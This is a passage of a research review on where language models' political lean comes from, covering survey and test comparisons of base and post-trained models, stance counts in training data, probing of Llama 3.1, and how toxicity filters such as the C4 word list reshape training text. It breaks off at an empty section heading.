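In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They then measured how far these probabilities were from the answers of 60 groups of Americans, such as liberals or people over 65.

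The measure counts steps along the answer scale. Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all". If a model always picks the first option, while half of a group picks the first and half the second, they are half a step apart on average. Dividing by the longest possible distance (three steps) and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match.

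| Model | Type | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals | Liberals minus conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | Base | 0.810 | 0.822 | 0.798 | −0.012 |
| text-ada-001 | Post-trained | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.696 | −0.011 |
| davinci | Base | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 | +0.001 |
| text-davinci-001 | Post-trained | 0.707 | 0.716 | 0.715 | +0.008 |
| text-davinci-002 | Post-trained | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.767 | +0.019 |
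| text-davinci-003 | Post-trained | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 | +0.038 |
| j1-grande | Base | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.786 | −0.014 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | Post-trained | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.788 | +0.008 |

The base models were closest to moderates and about as close to conservatives as to liberals. OpenAI's two newest models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were closest to liberals. However, the gap of 0.038 is small, about a ninth of the distance between neighbouring answers on a question with four options.

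In the table, text-davinci-003 was also further than davinci from every group, by 0.053 for liberals and 0.090 for conservatives. This is partly because it usually put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer, while real groups are more divided. For example, its approval of Joe Biden was above 99 percent. The model did not reproduce the range of liberal opinion, and Santurkar and colleagues describe the result as close to a caricature of liberals. It was still closer to conservatives on some topics, such as religion.

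It isn't clear how much of the shift came from post-training. OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a newer base model than davinci, so the two differ in more than their post-training. Judging by their names, the closest OpenAI pairs are ada with text-ada-001 and davinci with text-davinci-001. The gap moved towards liberals by only 0.001 in the first pair and 0.007 in the second. It moved by 0.022 in the AI21 pair, although AI21 may have given j1-grande some instruction training too.

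Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups whose opinions were closest to those of OpenAI's post-trained models resembled the workers OpenAI said it had hired for an earlier model, who were mostly young and college-educated. They did not conclude that the workers caused the lean, because OpenAI has not published the data or described the workforce behind its commercial models. They cite a 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues, who used questions written by a language model and also found that models trained on human feedback often took left-leaning positions.

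In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) used political tests instead of surveys, giving 11 tests to 24 chat models ten times each in December 2023 and January 2024. On the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10, the models averaged −3.7 on the economic scale and −4.2 on the social scale, which puts them on the libertarian left. Most of the other tests also placed them left of centre. The exception was the Nolan Test, which classified most of them as centrists.

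Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored close to the political centre, but so did answers that Rozado drew at random. The base models gave no valid answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the chat models. Many of the base models' other answers were hard to interpret. The program that classified the answers agreed with Rozado's own reading 93 percent of the time for chat models but only 56 percent of the time for base models.

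Rozado calls the base-model results inconclusive. They fit both the theory that post-training creates the lean and the theory that the lean comes from web text and shows only once a model can answer coherently. In a further experiment, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on about 7 million tokens of partisan text was enough to move it to the left or the right. This shows that fine-tuning can produce a lean, but not that ordinary fine-tuning did so in the 24 chat models. Rozado does not accuse developers of planning the lean, and suggests that it may be an "unintentional byproduct" of instructions to annotators or of prevailing cultural norms. Some developers may also have trained their models on ChatGPT's answers and copied its lean, though Rozado doubts that this explains every case.

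A year later, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) used three methods that do not require a model to pick from a list of answers. The first counted phrases that Democrats or Republicans use disproportionately in Congress, such as "gun violence" and "balanced budget". The second used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the models' policy recommendations leaned left or right, and the third used it to rate how favourably the models wrote about 290 public figures. Base models leaned mildly to the left on all three, and chat models leaned further left. On a fourth measure, a set of standard political tests, the base models again scored near the centre.

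This is better evidence that the lean starts before post-training, but Rozado notes that the Democratic phrases may simply be more common in everyday language. If so, almost any ordinary prose, including a base model's, would look slightly Democratic. That objection does not apply to the other two methods, but both rely on judgements by GPT-4o-mini, which is itself a chat model.

### What the training data contain

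If the lean starts before post-training, it should be visible in the text that base models learn from. In the 2026 revision of *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues looked for it in the data behind three open models: Pythia, Falcon 2 and OLMo 3. They chose these models because their pre-training data do not overlap, so shared documents could not explain any similarity between them. Only OLMo 3 came with its post-training data and copies of the model saved at each stage.

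They sorted samples of between 145,000 and 474,000 documents per dataset into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral, leaving out collections of code and mathematics.

| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
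| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, mid-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| SFT data | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The post-training data are much more lopsided because the right-leaning share falls by about five sixths between Dolma 3 and the SFT data, while the left-leaning share falls by about two fifths. The SFT data for the previous model, OLMo 2, were even more lopsided, with 2,863 left-leaning documents and 242 right-leaning ones, a ratio of nearly 12 to 1.

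The ratio of 4.46 for preference data is the hardest figure to interpret. Preference optimization depends on the contrast between two answers, so a pair in which both lean left may not push the model in either political direction. The ratio describes the text in the dataset and could overstate or understate what the model learns from it.

### How reliable the counts are

Ceron and colleagues used two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, to classify documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. When only one model labelled a document neutral, they used the other model's label. When one labelled it left and the other right, they used Gemma's label. They first tested this method on 2,923 American news articles that people had already labelled. It correctly identified 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, mostly because it misclassified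 the rest as neutral. If it made the same errors on web pages, the true ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents in Dolma 3 would be about 2.25 rather than 1.77.

Errors in the other direction, where neutral documents are marked as political, could matter more. The classifiers marked 14 percent of the neutral news articles as left or right. The rate must be far lower for ordinary web pages, since the classifiers marked only 6 percent of Dolma 3 as political. But about 97 percent of the SFT data are neutral, so if the classifiers wrongly marked 1 percent of those neutral documents as left-leaning, the errors would make up over 40 percent of the left-leaning total. A second test, on 145 documents from a pre-training corpus, gave better results, but it included no neutral documents and so could not measure this error.

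The error is plausible because the classifiers had instructions to consider word choice as well as positions, with "social justice" as an example of a progressive policy. A reply that urges respect for people of all backgrounds takes no side on most contested issues, but a classifier following these instructions might well call it left-leaning. Such replies are much more common in training data for assistants than on the web.

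Ceron and colleagues also checked for a left-leaning skew in the pre-training data by counting documents from news outlets with a known lean. Left-leaning outlets supplied 85 percent of the matched documents in Dolma 3, but 74 of the 94 listed outlets (79 percent) lean left, so a corpus that drew equally on every outlet would have produced almost the same figure. The count also included only documents that the classifiers had already marked as political. The check shows that large American news sites lean left more often than right, but it adds little evidence about the rest of the corpus.

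None of these problems is likely to reverse the skew in the pre-training data, where the classifiers tend to miss left-leaning text. The size of the jump in the post-training data is less certain.

### From documents to stances

Because counting left-leaning documents doesn't show which positions they take, Ceron and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to record whether each political document supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or tighter limits on migration. The score for a policy is the number of supporting documents minus the number opposing, divided by the total of the two. In RefinedWeb, 658 documents supported a larger welfare state and 310 opposed it, a score of 0.36. Tighter limits on migration had 234 documents in support and 280 opposed, a score of −0.09. GPT-5.4 mini was least reliable on law and order, where 69 percent of its labels matched human judgement.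 Two human annotators also disagreed fairly often on some policies, especially budget cuts.

They then measured the models' stances on the same eight policies, using 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries. They gave each model 72 versions of every statement (six wordings, each with 12 sets of instructions) and sampled 30 answers to each version. The wordings included negations and reversals, so a model that agreed with everything would score near zero.

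OLMo 3's stances had the same direction at every stage of training. They favoured welfare, environmental protection, international cooperation and minority rights, and opposed free-market policies, budget cuts and limits on migration. The base model's stances were weaker, and two of the eight were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Falcon 2 showed a similar pattern. Pythia had no significant stance on four policies and a slight stance in favour of limits on migration.

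The models' stances closely tracked those in their training data. The correlation was 0.91 between the OLMo 3 base model and its mid-training data, 0.96 between the SFT model and its SFT data, and 0.88 on average across all comparisons. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match between data and model is largely in place before post-training begins.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each rests on only eight points, one per policy. Support is the left-wing position on four policies and the right-wing position on the other four. A model that mildly favoured the first four and mildly opposed the rest would correlate strongly with any left-leaning corpus, whether or not it had learned from that corpus. The four pre-training corpora are also very similar. Their average correlation is 0.96, and RefinedWeb and The Pile correlate at 0.997. Falcon 2 would therefore match The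 Pile, which it was not trained on, about as well as its own training data.

Correlation also does not measure the strength of stances. If SFT doubled the strength of all a model's stances, their correlation with the data would not change. The small rise from 0.91 to 0.96 therefore does not show that post-training added little. Stances are significantly stronger in the SFT data than in the pre-training data on five of the eight policies, and in the preference data on three, which suggests that post-training added more than the correlations reflect.

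A third factor could also produce both the stances in the data and those in the model. The SFT data for a new model often include answers written by older models, in which case any political lean in the data may have come from those models. Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations don't establish cause, and that changing the data would not necessarily change the model in proportion. To test whether the data cause the model's stances, researchers would have to train the same model on different data and compare the results.

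The finding that the base model already leans left doesn't depend on the correlations, and it is the most useful result for judging what post-training changes. However, Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data in mid-training, so the "base" model that Ceron and colleagues tested may have learned some of its stances from text written in the style of an assistant. This is less likely for Pythia, because its training data, The Pile, dates from 2020, before chatbots became popular. Pythia also has the weakest left lean, but it gave so many invalid answers that this may mean little.

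### Inside Llama 3.1

Tam studied both the internal states and the output of the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. At each of its 32 layers, the model represents the text so far as a list of 4,096 numbers, called a hidden state. Tam fed the Instruct model 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and fitted a formula, called a probe, that predicts the author's party from the hidden state. The best predictions came from layer 18. Given one tweet from each party, the probe gave the Republican tweet a higher score 93.5 percent of the time.

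Tam then gave both versions of the model 84 unfinished sentences. Some were political, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", and some were not, such as "The best way to cook a steak is...". The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, where higher means more Republican. The Instruct model's scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.39, a range less than a quarter as wide.

The text changed in a similar way. The base model tended to adopt whatever partisan voice the sentence suggested. It wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege", but also that Medicare for All would be "a disaster for the American people". When the sentence was about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, it wrote in the Foundation's voice. The Instruct model called abortion a complex and sensitive topic and listed arguments on each side, and it described the Heritage Foundation from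 the outside.

Almost all of the Instruct model's scores were slightly positive, which is the right-leaning direction, but Tam shows that this is probably an accident of measurement. Tam analysed the scores by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each hidden state down into a few features from a dictionary of 32,768. About two thirds of the average score of 0.169 was a constant that came from training the autoencoder on congressional tweets. Most of the features' contribution came from a single feature that responds to numbered lists, citations and formal phrasing. Republicans in the sample happened to write more tweets in that style, which assistants also use constantly.

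Tam also identified five features that respond to recognisable political content, such as attacks on Biden or advocacy on abortion and guns. None of them was active in the Instruct model on any of the 84 sentences. This is suggestive, but they were rarely active in the base model either. The anti-Biden feature responded to one sentence, and the abortion and guns feature responded to six, including ones about healthy breakfasts and buying a car.

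The most direct test was to push the model's hidden state along one of these features as it wrote. With a strong push along the anti-Biden feature, the base model wrote that diversity programmes in the federal government "are a joke". The Instruct model, given the same push, still wrote a balanced description. Tam concludes that post-training leaves the model's knowledge of partisanship in place but stops that knowledge from influencing what it writes.

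Saying that post-training "cuts" the connection is probably too strong. In earlier work, Tam pushed the same Instruct model along the whole party direction and reversed the stance of some of its answers. In the newer experiment, the strongest push along the anti-Biden feature moved the party score by 1.5 points, compared with 12 points for the strongest push along the whole direction. The Instruct model's stances may change only under large pushes, in which case post-training weakened the connection without removing it.

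Tam acknowledges a further limit on what the narrowing of the scores shows. The probe was trained on the Instruct model, so its scores have a clear partisan meaning only for that model. The base model may represent party along a somewhat different direction, and a fair comparison would need a second probe trained on it. Part of the narrowing could also reflect the change in style, since the Instruct model used only 244 different features across the 84 sentences, while the base model used 706. A model that begins nearly every answer in the same explanatory style will have more uniform hidden states whatever its politics.

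### Why the studies disagree

Santurkar et al. and Rozado (2024) suggest that post-training creates a left lean, Ceron et al. suggest that it strengthens an existing one, and Tam suggests that it produces neutrality. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different kinds of questions and tested models from different years.

Post-training seems to make models more decisive when a question forces them to choose, and more balanced when it doesn't. When Haller and colleagues had Llama 3.1 models predict politicians' answers, the larger base model gave "yes" a probability close to 55 percent on most questions, with a standard deviation of 9 points. In the post-trained version the standard deviation was 41 points, and the model was usually close to certain of "yes" or "no". The models were predicting other people's answers, not giving their own stances, but the same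 sharpening on a political test would turn a slight lean into a strong one. Tam instead gave models from the same family unfinished sentences, which let them explain both sides.

Tam also suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may be an artefact of forced choice. That can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model also leans left in free text. *IssueBench* (2025) tested eight assistants, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, by having them write texts about 212 issues. The prompts named each issue without taking a side. On 55 issues most of the Llama model's texts were balanced, but on 57 it was consistently favourable and on 43 consistently critical. Some of this consistency is expected, since the list includes about 25 subjects, such as the Holocaust and domestic violence, on which nearly everyone agrees. But the researchers also had data on American voters for 20 issues,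 and on 17 of those all the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

The choice of issues probably accounts for much of the difference between these results and Tam's. In *IssueBench*, GPT-4o mini was almost always balanced about the ethics of abortion, but it consistently favoured gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, which also divide Americans. A model may have learned to present both sides of the most famous controversies but not of every contested issue. Several of Tam's political sentences were about famous controversies, such as abortion and Donald Trump. The two studies also measured balance differently. Tam read the answers and judged them, while *IssueBench* used a classifier tested against human labels.

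Osman and colleagues' results fall in between. Neutral answers became more common after post-training but still made up less than a quarter of all answers, and most of the finished models supported Democrats' posts more than Republicans'. Post-training can therefore increase neutrality without removing the lean from the answers that still take a side.

The age of the models also matters. The base models in the two oldest studies answered questions so poorly that a real political lean could have gone unnoticed. Newer base models answer more coherently, partly because developers now add instruction data before post-training. Their web training data also contains text written by chatbots, so they may pick up some of the style and opinions of earlier assistants before any post-training. A lean that first appeared in post-training in 2022 could therefore now be present in the base model.

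For recent models, the evidence best supports the view that post-training strengthens an existing lean. Base models leaned mildly left on most of Rozado's later measures and in the tests by Ceron and colleagues, and finished models leaned further left. But some of this increase probably occurs only because finished models give fewer random answers, and none of these studies measures how much. The evidence that post-training creates a new lean is weak because it depends on interpreting a base model's random answers as moderation. Tam's evidence of neutrality is good, but it covers only one small model and one kind of prompt.

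### Why none of the studies isolates harmlessness training

Each of these studies compares a model before and after all of its post-training. Llama 3.1, for example, was trained to answer questions, write code, format lists and refuse dangerous requests in the same process, and training on any of these could have changed its stances. Santurkar et al. and Rozado had even less information to work with, since most of the companies whose models they tested keep their post-training data private.

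Explanations that involve harmlessness are therefore still guesses. *IssueBench* suggests that models may support same-sex marriage because developers trained them to be fair and kind, not because Democrats support it. But models might also support it because most of the web pages they learned from did, and the researchers say they can't rule out either explanation.

Ceron and colleagues came closest to an answer, because they had the OLMo 3 data and the model at each stage of training. When they grouped the political documents by topic, two groups looked like safety examples, with "harmful", "stereotypes", "respect" and "inclusive" among their most typical words. Both groups were among the 20 most common topics in the SFT data for left-leaning and right-leaning documents. But they did not analyse these groups separately, so it is unknown how much of the 6.28 to 1 skew comes from safety data.

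Even a separate count would need care. The words "user", "request" and "assistant" are also typical of one of these groups, which suggests that the classifiers process the request along with the reply. If a user asks for an attack on immigrants and the assistant declines, the document could count as right-leaning because of the request, although it trains the model to refuse that request. If the assistant adds a paragraph praising diversity, the same document could count as left-leaning.

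## What toxicity filters remove from training data

Developers apply toxicity filters before training the base model, so comparing the base model with its finished version cannot show what the filters did. A filter could make some groups of people or one side of a political dispute rarer in the training text, or change the stance the model later expresses. Any of these effects could occur without the others. Researchers have documented the effect on groups since 2021. They know much less about the effect on political balance, and they do not appear to have tested the effect on stance.

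### Site lists, word lists and classifiers

The simplest filter blocks whole websites, often using a public blacklist called UT1. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) names the web dataset FineWeb and the training data for Llama 3 as examples of its use. UT1 is still in use as the second of 13 steps in a pipeline for cleaning web text described in *FLUX* (2026). A site list can remove a lot of pornography, but it misses abuse on ordinary sites.

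A word-list filter removes any text that contains a listed word, regardless of context. The best-studied case is C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), which Google engineers built from web pages collected in April 2019. They dropped every page that contained a word from a list of over 400, according to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*. The list was originally written to keep obscenities out of a search engine's suggestions. In one collection of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found many uses of "bitch", all about dogs or other animals. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that the C4 list rejected about half the pages in one test collection for discussing sexual selection, a topic in evolutionary biology.

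Toxicity filters remove text that scores above a chosen threshold on a classifier, which is trained on examples that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. The best known is Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which was trained on comments from online forums. Its scores measure how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe it is, so a text that scores 0.7 is not necessarily nastier than one that scores 0.5. Classifiers can take context into account, but they make odd mistakes on unfamiliar kinds of text. When Arnett and colleagues tried one on historical documents, it tended to give higher scores to passages with many capital letters and seemed oversensitive to words such as "army" and "fear".

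### Why the errors fall unevenly

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why classifiers make more mistakes about some groups than others. The people who label the examples often don't know African American English and mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so the names of those groups appear often in the toxic examples. Suppose 40 of every 100 comments mentioning Muslims are abusive, compared with 8 of every 100 other comments. A classifier that relied only on whether a comment mentioned Muslims would score every such comment at 0.4, even one giving a mosque's opening hours, and a filter with a threshold of 0.3 would remove it.

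Unequal errors change the make-up of what is left. In another invented example, a collection holds 100 harmless documents in standard English and 60 in a minority dialect. The filter wrongly removes 10 percent of the standard documents and 30 percent of the dialect ones, which leaves 90 and 42. The ratio between them rises from 1.67 to 2.14. In general, if a filter removes a share a of one kind of document and a share b of the other,

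new ratio = old ratio × (1 − a) / (1 − b).

Here the multiplier is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. With error rates of 1 and 3 percent, it would be only 1.02, although the error rate for the dialect would still be three times as high. Very unfair mistakes can therefore have little effect on the training data if the filter makes few of them.

### The C4 blocklist

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without the word list used to filter it. The list cut the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. It removed 8 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the text, so the average removed document was more than three times as long as the average document that remained. Long documents have more chances to contain a listed word, so a court judgment or a transcript of a parliamentary debate is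 more likely to be removed than a short product page.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Of the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientations were the most likely to appear in removed documents. In samples they read, they judged 22 percent of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 36 percent of those that mentioned "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the removals in those samples were therefore what the engineers intended, but the mistakes included discussions of same-sex marriage.

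Removal rates differed more by dialect. The list removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2 percent in white-aligned English. By the formula above, it multiplied the ratio of documents in white-aligned English to those in African American English by about 1.6.

Even so, the list was not the main reason why African American English is rare in C4. The dialect accounts for 0.07 percent of the finished documents, against 97.8 percent for white-aligned English, a ratio of roughly 1,400 to 1. Working backwards gives a ratio of about 860 to 1 before the engineers applied the list. They also kept only pages that a language detector rated as English with at least 99 percent confidence, which may have contributed. These figures are approximate because the dialect model learned from tweets, and people write differently on web pages.

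### Detoxified models and minority language

Xu and colleagues tested whether such errors affect the model. They made GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, less toxic in several ways, such as training it further on harmless comments or using a classifier to steer its output. They then measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. If perplexity doubles, the probability the model gives the actual next token halves, on a geometric average. With one steering method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minorities.

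Detoxification also made the models worse at handling African American English. The original GPT-2 already had about three times the perplexity on tweets in that dialect, and a strong setting of another method raised the ratio to almost 400. Human judges also found that the detoxified models tended to change the subject when continuing these tweets. Some of the damage probably came from training the methods on forum comments and testing them on tweets. Xu and colleagues blame biased labels, which is plausible, but they did not repeat the experiment with corrected labels. They also mention Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

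Most of those methods leave the original training text alone, but Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) filtered it in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained the same 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 and on three versions of C4 with high-scoring documents on Perspective removed. Then they gave each model harmless prompts and counted how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

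| Perspective threshold | Documents kept | Prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| No extra filter | 100% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% |

Removing the first 15 percent of documents lowered the toxicity rate by 16 points, and removing a further 63 percent lowered it by only 11 more. Welbl and colleagues also found that their methods for reducing toxicity made models worse at text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects. All three filtering thresholds are stricter than the 0.3 to 0.9 range recommended in Perspective's documentation, so the side effects of ordinary filtering are probably smaller.

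In another experiment, they left the training text unchanged and used a classifier to choose among several possible outputs. This lowered the toxicity rate to 5 percent, below what the strictest training filter achieved. A political shift that came only from the training filter would therefore be hard to defend as a necessary result of avoiding harm, although a classifier that selects outputs could introduce a tilt of its own.

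Filtering can also make a model worse at recognising abuse. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on data that differed in age, sources and filters. Removing toxic documents made the models less likely to write abuse but less able to identify it, even after further training on labelled examples. During harmlessness training, a model that has seen little abuse may therefore have more trouble learning to distinguish an insult to immigrants from a harsh argument against immigration, though the study did not test this.

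### Newer audits

Outsiders can no longer examine most of the important filters. For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) reviewed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones describe filtering in general terms or leave it out. The reports for GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3 mention no filter for harmful text. So the two researchers ran seven published filters on web pages from 2024 and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. Their table uses "post-colonial" for people from former colonies and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

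| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
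| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The toxicity filters in the first five rows removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men in nearly every comparison, but they removed little overall. Before filtering, the text had 3.84 mentions of Western men for each mention of a Western woman, and the C4 list raised this only to 3.92. The last two rows show quality filters, which keep documents that resemble a reference collection. The one based on OpenWebText, a set of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, lowered the ratio to 3.18, a change about eight times as large as the C4 list's.

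These percentages probably understate the list's effect on C4, because Stranisci and Hardmeier counted single sentences while Google's engineers dropped whole pages. Some of the skew also follows from the filters' purpose. For example, the most frequently removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor.

A second audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), reports much larger gaps, but only among sentences that at least one of four filters had already flagged. Within that set, the C4 list flagged 76.8 percent of sentences about transgender people and 48.5 percent of those about cisgender people. For women and men, the rates were 61.4 and 47.3 percent. These rates don't measure how often filters flag sentences about each group in general. A group could have a high rate on the C4 list simply because the other three filters rarely flag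 sentences about it.

Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of the content that the filters flagged. The sample deliberately contained many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed, so the figure doesn't measure how often filters err in ordinary use, but it supports the view that many removals are mistakes.

### Which political text goes missing

None of these audits classifies the removed text as left-wing or right-wing. The C4 list does remove some political writing. It contains the word "sex", so it removes pages on sex education and on whether sports should separate athletes by biological sex. The most common match in Stranisci and Hardmeier's sample was "dick", which is also a man's name, so the list may well remove articles about Dick Cheney. But supporters and opponents of sex education both use the phrase, and if a filter removed their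 pages at equal rates, the balance between them would stay the same.

Removing text about minorities and removing hostile text could also have opposite political effects. Suppose a collection has 600 pages in favour of gay rights and 400 against. If the filter removes 20 percent of the supportive pages because they discuss sex, and 30 percent of the opposing pages because they contain slurs, 480 and 280 remain. The ratio of supportive to opposing pages rises from 1.5 to 1.71, a move to the left. If the rates are swapped, 420 and 320 remain and the ratio falls to 1.31. The filter removes about a quarter of the writing on gay rights in both cases, so evidence that it removes text about gay people is not enough to establish the direction of any political effect.

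You, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Model in Bias*, come closest to measuring the balance. They used a language model with different personas to label text from C4 on 15 political topics. The text leaned clearly left on social questions such as abortion and LGBTQ rights, and was fairly balanced on economic ones. They labeled only text that survived the filter, so the web may have leaned the same way before filtering. Researchers could test this by labeling and comparing the two versions of C4 that Dodge and colleagues published, with and without the word list.

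The indirect evidence suggests that the older filters have a small effect on political balance. Ceron and colleagues found a similar left lean in collections that developers had filtered in different ways. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's data, politicians were the second most mentioned occupation among Western men but only the fourth most removed. Among post-colonial women, they were second in mentions and outside the top five in removals. Filters therefore seem to remove sentences about politicians no more often than other sentences, and perhaps less often. This is only a rough guide to how filters treat text about contested issues, because much of that text names no politician.

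Guardrails, newer classifiers that check a finished model's inputs and outputs, would probably remove more partisan text than a word list does if developers used them to clean training data. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, all three guardrails flagged a sentence accusing Democrats of letting in huge numbers of foreigners to gain voters, but none of the four training filters did. One guardrail, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, judged some sentences unsafe that the training filters had passed, and it categorized 22.8 percent of these as "politically sensitive." Ball and Hackemann write that censors can remove a particular fact or event with keywords but need a classifier to remove a viewpoint.

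What a filter removes also depends on how its developers define toxicity. Arnett and colleagues count bias against people's immigration status as toxic and score it from 0 to 3, with a 1 for text that only implies it. An essay in favour of admitting fewer refugees could easily get a 1 from a suspicious reader, or from the language model that supplied most of the labels. Arnett and colleagues propose keeping mildly toxic texts with a warning and having the worst ones rewritten in "detoxified" form. Rewriting keeps a document in the dataset but could soften or reverse the opinion in it, and that change would not show up in a count of removed documents.

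Some filters are political by design. TildeOpen (2026), which describes a multilingual European model, reports blocking sites known for disinformation, whatever their language, and removing Russian-language text on certain topics. The paper argues that Russian law suppresses dissent on those topics, so an unfiltered sample would over-represent the state's position. Any resulting change in the model's stance on the war in Ukraine would be intended.

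Training data also loses political text for reasons unrelated to toxicity. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), 18.5 percent of politically balanced sites block OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects pages for training, compared with 7.3 percent of strongly left-wing sites and 7.0 percent of strongly right-wing sites. If a developer respects those blocks, the ratio of partisan to balanced sites rises by about 14 percent, while the ratio of left-wing to right-wing sites hardly changes.

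### Whether filtering changes a model's stance

To find out whether a toxicity filter changes a model's stance, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the filter and then ask both versions about contested issues. No published study appears to have done this. Welbl and colleagues had suitable pairs of models but tested them for toxicity, general language ability and coverage of different groups. Longpre and colleagues also had such pairs, but tested how well they answered questions and how they wrote and recognized abuse. They did use a dataset about the political affiliation of people who write tweets, PoliAffs, but to study the age of training data.

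Toxicity filters would probably change a model's political bias if they changed the political balance of its training text enough. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, traced political biases from training text into models, and You and colleagues also report that bias in web text can carry over into a model's answers. But filters may change the balance only slightly. A filter that removed 2 percent of left-leaning pages and 5 percent of right-leaning ones would raise a left-to-right ratio of 1.70 to only 1.75. A threshold as strict as 0.05, which removed 78 percent of C4's documents, could change the balance much more.

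A filter might also change how a model argues without changing which side it takes. If the filter removed the angriest writing from both sides, the model would learn each position mainly from its calmer advocates. Its case for closing the border, for example, might then be more polite and more persuasive than one learned from the unfiltered web, and a left–right score would not show the difference.

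*Alignment Pretraining* studies how text about AI affects a model's behaviour, but its design is a good one for the missing experiment. The researchers used keywords to find documents about AI, which made up 9.3 percent of the main training data, and replaced them with random documents from the rest, so the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount of text. Welbl and colleagues did not replace what they removed, so their strictest filter also left the model with less varied data. A political version would also have to give both models the same instruction training, without political or safety examples, because base models often answer political questions almost at random.

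## Which training stage and which data move stances

Nobody seems to have run that experiment on a toxicity filter, but researchers have run similar ones on post-training. They train a base model on data they have chosen and question it at intervals. This lets them tie a change in stance to one dataset or one stage of training, which they couldn't do by comparing finished models.

Bhatia and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments. They started from four base models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. They saved copies of each model during training and asked every copy 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. Each copy wrote five free-form answers to every question, each up to 256 tokens long. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic.

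Averaging these probabilities over all the answers on a topic gives one number for each stance, and the three numbers add up to 1. The drift magnitude for a stance s is the change in its number between two points in training:

M(s) = v_after(s) − v_before(s)

If 30 percent of answers about immigration are neutral before a training stage and 50 percent are neutral after it, the drift magnitude for neutrality is 0.20, or 20 percentage points. "Support" means support for the topic itself, so whether it leans left or right depends on the topic. In the United States, support for immigration is more common on the left and support for the death penalty is more common on the right.

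### Neutral answers from WildChat, supportive ones from Alpaca

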